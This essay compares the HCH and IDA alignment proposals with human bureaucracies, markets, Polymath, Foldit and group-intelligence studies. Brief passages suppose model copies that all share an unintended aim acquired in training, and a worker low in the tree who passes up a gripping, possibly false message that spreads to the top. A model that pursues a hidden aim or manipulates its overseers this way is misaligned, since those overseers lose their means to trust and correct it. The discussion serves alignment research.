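In 2022 a critic of HCH argued that the record of human bureaucracies is already discouraging. A bureaucracy gives each person a small piece of a problem and passes the results up a hierarchy, much like the tree in HCH. In the critic's view, most people in a bureaucracy mean well, but it still performs badly because good coordinators and clean ways to split a problem are both scarce. A split is clean if the people working on each part need to know very little about the other parts. The critic accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets have such splits and work well. But a method for aligning AI has to split every subproblem it meets, and one important subproblem that people can't split could ruin the answer.

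When a business owner asks a lawyer to draft a contract, the owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but each knows little of what the other knows. The critic expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to do much better than the pair. For centuries people have had strong reasons to solve this problem, and there is still no general solution.

Someone who relies on a language model's expertise is in the same position as the owner relying on the lawyer. Sandwiching experiments study this situation by having non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do, then comparing the results with an expert's. The critic thought the outcome could already be predicted from how pairs of humans had done. Others replied that sandwiching can test any way of getting good work out of a model, including ways that don't split the problem, and that the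 owner and the lawyer are held back mainly by slow communication between two people.

A field experiment with mixed groups suggests that a model can ease this problem. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs of a technical and a commercial specialist, and gave some of them a language model to help. People working alone with the model did about as well as pairs without it. Without the model, technical and commercial staff each tended to propose solutions from their own field, but with it their proposals were more balanced. Each person could apparently get some of the other's expertise without having to brief a colleague. The experiment measured the quality of proposals rather than finished products, so it doesn't show whether the ideas would have worked.

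Some questions are easy to split because the definition of a term in them supplies the parts. In a public question-and-answer session, *AMA*, Ought used the example "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who received the treatment, so the question splits into one about each group. Questions about whether a contract or a transit system is good are harder to split because nobody has a similar definition of either.

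### Who sees the whole problem

In factored cognition, most workers never see the whole problem, while in some of the best-known open collaborations everyone does. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to work on a problem together. They looked for a new proof of a theorem about a generalised form of noughts and crosses. The theorem states that on a board with enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed share of the cells without completing a line. Gowers hoped that no one would have to think very hard, because each person would contribute small ideas. He and Michael Nielsen later counted 27 contributors and about 800 comments over 37 days, by which time the group had the core of a proof.

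Small contributions fit factored cognition, but every participant could read the whole discussion, so someone could notice that a comment on one approach removed an obstacle in another. In HCH this happens only if a person higher in the tree thinks to ask. However, the comments came to about 170,000 words, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most mathematicians couldn't follow a discussion ten times as long, whereas a tree can grow without anyone having to read more.

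Foldit, a computer game from the University of Washington, shows each player an entire protein to fold into different shapes. In 2011, its players took about three weeks to produce a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus. Scientists then used this model to determine the enzyme's structure, which they had been trying to do for over ten years. A program scores every shape, so players can see that someone else's is better without understanding why. HCH has no such score, so the person at each node has to judge the replies.

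An engineer with experience of many design teams thinks that new products also need people with a wide view. Ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlaps. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone finds out what customers need. The engineer expected that a project would collapse if it instead had 100 people, each with a tenth of the time.

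Christiano and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a person is asked to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They hoped that the person could split the question by looking at small parts of the document as needed. For the laser, the person would have to ask about the algorithm before knowing that it was relevant. Someone with a good list of standard questions might do so, but might also miss a connection that an engineer who knew both parts would see immediately.

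Markets coordinate many more people with much less shared knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and other people use less of it without knowing why. The price is enough because they only need to know how scarce tin has become. Someone comparing transit systems also needs reasons, which one number can't convey.

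### Different people or copies of one

Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a well-known argument for diversity in 2004. In their simulation, searchers look for the highest of many random values arranged in a circle. Each searcher has three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11, and moves forward by one of them if that leads to a higher value. When none of the three steps leads to a higher value, the next searcher takes over from the same point. A copy with the same step sizes would also be stuck, but a searcher with different ones might make progress. Random groups tended to beat groups of the best individual searchers, because the best ones had similar step sizes.

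The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem published with this simulation follows almost directly from its assumptions, one of which is that someone in the pool can improve on any point short of the best. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues showed that the simulation's result also depends on how random the values are. On smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values, groups of the best searchers could do better. These objections weaken the claim that diversity matters more than ability, but identical searchers with the same starting point still add nothing to each other's work.

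Copies in HCH usually get different questions, so they don't all get stuck in the same place. Their similarity matters more when several of them estimate or judge the same thing. For numerical estimates, there is an exact formula:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

Suppose a tunnel will cost $500 million and three engineers estimate $400 million, $550 million and $700 million. Their estimates are off by about $117 million on average, but the average of the estimates is off by only $50 million. In the formula, with figures in millions, this is 2,500 = 17,500 − 15,000. If three copies of one engineer all estimate $617 million, the last term is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

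Copies of one person share a vocabulary and habits of thought, which should make it easier for them to write instructions for each other. This may not help much with unfinished work. One researcher thought it would be hard to explain a difficult problem even to a copy of themselves.

Copies also change how an organisation can respond to a bad worker. A company with 100 programmers can dismiss the one who keeps submitting insecure code and lose only 1% of its staff. If the programmers are copies of one model, any correction to the model affects all 100. This is useful if the correction works, but the company can't dismiss the faulty worker and keep the rest.

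### What makes a human group effective

Members' abilities may not be the main reason some groups do better than others. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) describes two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in one study and 44% in the other. The paper compares c to general intelligence in individuals.

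The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. The first study had five tasks, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.28. With five equally correlated tasks, the first factor accounts for

(1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 42%

of the variation, and it would account for 20% even if the tasks were completely unrelated. The more useful result is that c predicted how well the 40 groups in this study later played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation with their members' average intelligence was only 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance with so few groups.

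Woolley and colleagues also found that cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c. Groups tended to do better if their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, but the correlation was 0.26, which accounts for only 7% of the variation. Groups tended to do worse if a few people dominated the conversation (a correlation of −0.41), though they measured turn-taking in only some of the groups.

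Later researchers disagreed about these findings. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that the data gave little support for a general factor. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley and Malone, pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and reported that how a group collaborated mattered more than its members' skill.

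If Bates and Gupta are right, a tree of capable copies should do well because its members are capable, whereas the work of Riedl and colleagues suggests that more depends on how the copies exchange information. Copies in weak HCH can't take turns in a conversation or notice that someone looks confused, so the wording of their questions and replies has to make up for this. None of these studies tested groups whose communication was this restricted.

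### Incentives and good intentions

Christiano and colleagues claim that copies of a model would have three advantages over a human team, one of which is that they would not have conflicting interests. In human organizations, employees compete for promotion, departments compete for money, and people paid by the task have a reason to hurry. This advantage depends on training having worked as intended, because if the model has acquired some other aim, every copy will have it.

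Defenders of HCH think it matters a great deal that its participants share the same aims. Economists attribute many inefficiencies of firms and markets to participants' different interests. If everyone shared the same aims, it would be hard to explain why large companies exist, since independent contractors could trade with each other instead. One critic replied that start-ups of about 20 people who mostly share a goal still have many coordination problems. People with the same aims may not know how much an action would burden someone else.

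Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the residents of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house $1 for each microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of infection. Someone whose evening out carried a risk of 20 microcovids would pay $20. The charge saved the residents from working out together how much each activity mattered to everyone. They didn't need it to prevent cheating, because they already trusted each other to be honest.

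HCH is an imaginary tree with unlimited workers, so it could put as much effort as necessary into finding out such costs. The shared house example therefore applies more to IDA and other systems that somebody has to pay for than to HCH.

Good intentions also don't stop a group from spreading bad messages. Someone near the bottom of a tree might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the warning is gripping enough, each person above may pass it on. The bottom level of the earlier tree of 12 million people has 9,765,625 people. If everyone passed up only the most gripping of the five replies they received, the person at the top would read the most gripping message of all 9,765,625, whether or not it was true. Real people would also consider whether it was true, but gripping falsehoods would still have an advantage.

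Human societies have the same problem, but people can test some claims by experiment. A tree that could run experiments on many of its subquestions would be less vulnerable, because an experiment can expose a false prediction however persuasive it is. The people in the tree could also watch for such messages, although most people probably overestimate how well a society of their own copies would do this.

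### The cost and order of work

A firm has to recruit, train and pay each new employee, while another copy of a model needs only computation. The copies also don't have to work together efficiently, as Christiano and colleagues point out. One programmer's rule of thumb, based on a handful of projects, is that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people would produce ten times as much as one person, at 100 times the wages. A company might not be able to afford this, but IDA could still learn from such a team if its answers were better than one member's.

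More output doesn't guarantee better answers, though. A company with 100 employees can give a hard problem to its best person for a month, so its success doesn't show that anyone split the problem. Factored cognition has to work when each person does only a small part. The growth of large companies is therefore weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

Copying a model also saves preparation time. If a procedure for splitting questions takes ten hours to learn, teaching it to 10,000 people takes a total of 100,000 hours of their time, whereas a developer can train a model on it once and copy the model. The critic accepted this as a real advantage, but thought researchers should therefore make it central to their proposals and test elaborate procedures on people. Ought's volunteers had little time to develop such a procedure.

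If a job has ten steps that each take a week and depend on the previous step, hiring ten people won't finish it any sooner, and most of them will be idle. Copies of a model can take turns, which is the third advantage in the 2018 paper. But each new copy has to work out from the last one's notes what it understood, as the players in Ought's relay did, whereas an employee who stays for the whole project remembers much of it.

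### Where the group's skill remains

Crowd workers take what they learned with them when they finish a task, unless the designer changes the workflow. A firm keeps its skill in its staff and manuals, and loses some when people leave. Polymath left a public record that anyone can study. Foldit players could save their methods as small programs, called recipes, which others used and modified.

Each copy in HCH starts in the same state, so nothing carries over from one question to the next. IDA is instead meant to train the whole team's skill into a model, which no human organisation can do.

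The drawback of distillation is that people can no longer read how the team worked, since the model doesn't contain the team's tree of questions and answers. A new manager can cross a bad rule out of a company manual, but a model has no such line to delete. The developer has to find the fault through tests or inspection and then retrain the model.

### Who sets the goal and designs the procedure

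In crowdsourcing, the person who posts a job sets its goal, and in a firm, the owners and managers set it. No one sets a goal for a market as a whole, so what it produces depends on what people are willing and able to pay for. Gowers chose Polymath's problem, but the volunteers decided whether to work on it. In IDA, the goal is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the AI. Christiano and colleagues note that if there were an independent measure of quality, a person wouldn't need to propose how to split the task, because an AI could search for the method that scored best.

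This gives the person in the tree a lot of responsibility, but how much they really decide depends on what kind of worker they are. There are three ways to picture them:

| The person in HCH | What they do | Why someone might trust the result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd worker | Reads a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly, asks subquestions and replies | The person means well and reasons like a human, and others can read the messages | Protection against handing control to a dangerous process by mistake |
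| A lookup table | Nothing, because safety researchers have prepared subquestions and code for perhaps 100 million possible questions | The researchers can test the rules and prove some of their properties | A way to handle anything the researchers didn't foresee |
| A worker with an overseer's manual | Studies the researchers' instructions for splitting questions and applies them | The researchers have studied how people use the manual and monitor their work | Much of the freedom to use personal judgement |

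Good intentions at each step of HCH don't show that the whole tree is safe, as Yudkowsky argued with the Chinese room. The crowd-worker version sounds safest because every step is ordinary human reasoning. In the other two versions, most of the safety comes from researchers who think about the whole system beforehand and have a wider view than anyone in the tree.

The manual is a compressed form of the table. Nobody could write down a German translation of every ten-word English sentence, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, mostly nonsense. But a school can train a translator to handle any sentence that comes up. Similarly, researchers could train someone to split questions that the researchers had never listed. This person would resemble the human computers of the 1930s, who also followed instructions from people who understood the full calculation.

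More planning removes part of HCH's original appeal. Some researchers liked the approach because a system that learned to reason in ways people endorse might handle problems its designers hadn't anticipated, which a table or a strict manual can't do. Firms face a similar choice between detailed rules and employees' discretion, but an employee who thinks a rule is wrong can usually ask what it is for.

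The table compares HCH and IDA with the human groups on each of these points:

| | Crowd workflow | Firm | Market | Polymath | HCH | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the whole problem | The designer | Managers, in part | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody sees all the work | Nobody has to |
| Members | Strangers | Specialists | Buyers and sellers | Volunteers | Copies of one person | A person and copies of a model |
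| Incentives | Pay per task | Pay, promotion and politics | Profit and personal needs | Interest and reputation | The person's own intentions | Whatever aims training produced |
| Cost of one more worker | Often a few cents per task | Recruitment, training and wages | Paid mostly by the newcomer | More comments for everyone to read | None, in theory | Computation |
| Order of work | Mostly fixed stages | Parallel and sequential | Mostly parallel | Open discussion | Parallel or sequential | Parallel or sequential |
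| Where skill remains | The workflow | Staff and manuals | Surviving firms | The public record and the participants | Nowhere | The trained model |
| Who sets the goal | The person who posts the job | Owners and managers | Nobody for the whole market | The organiser and the volunteers | The person being copied | The person who coordinates the copies |
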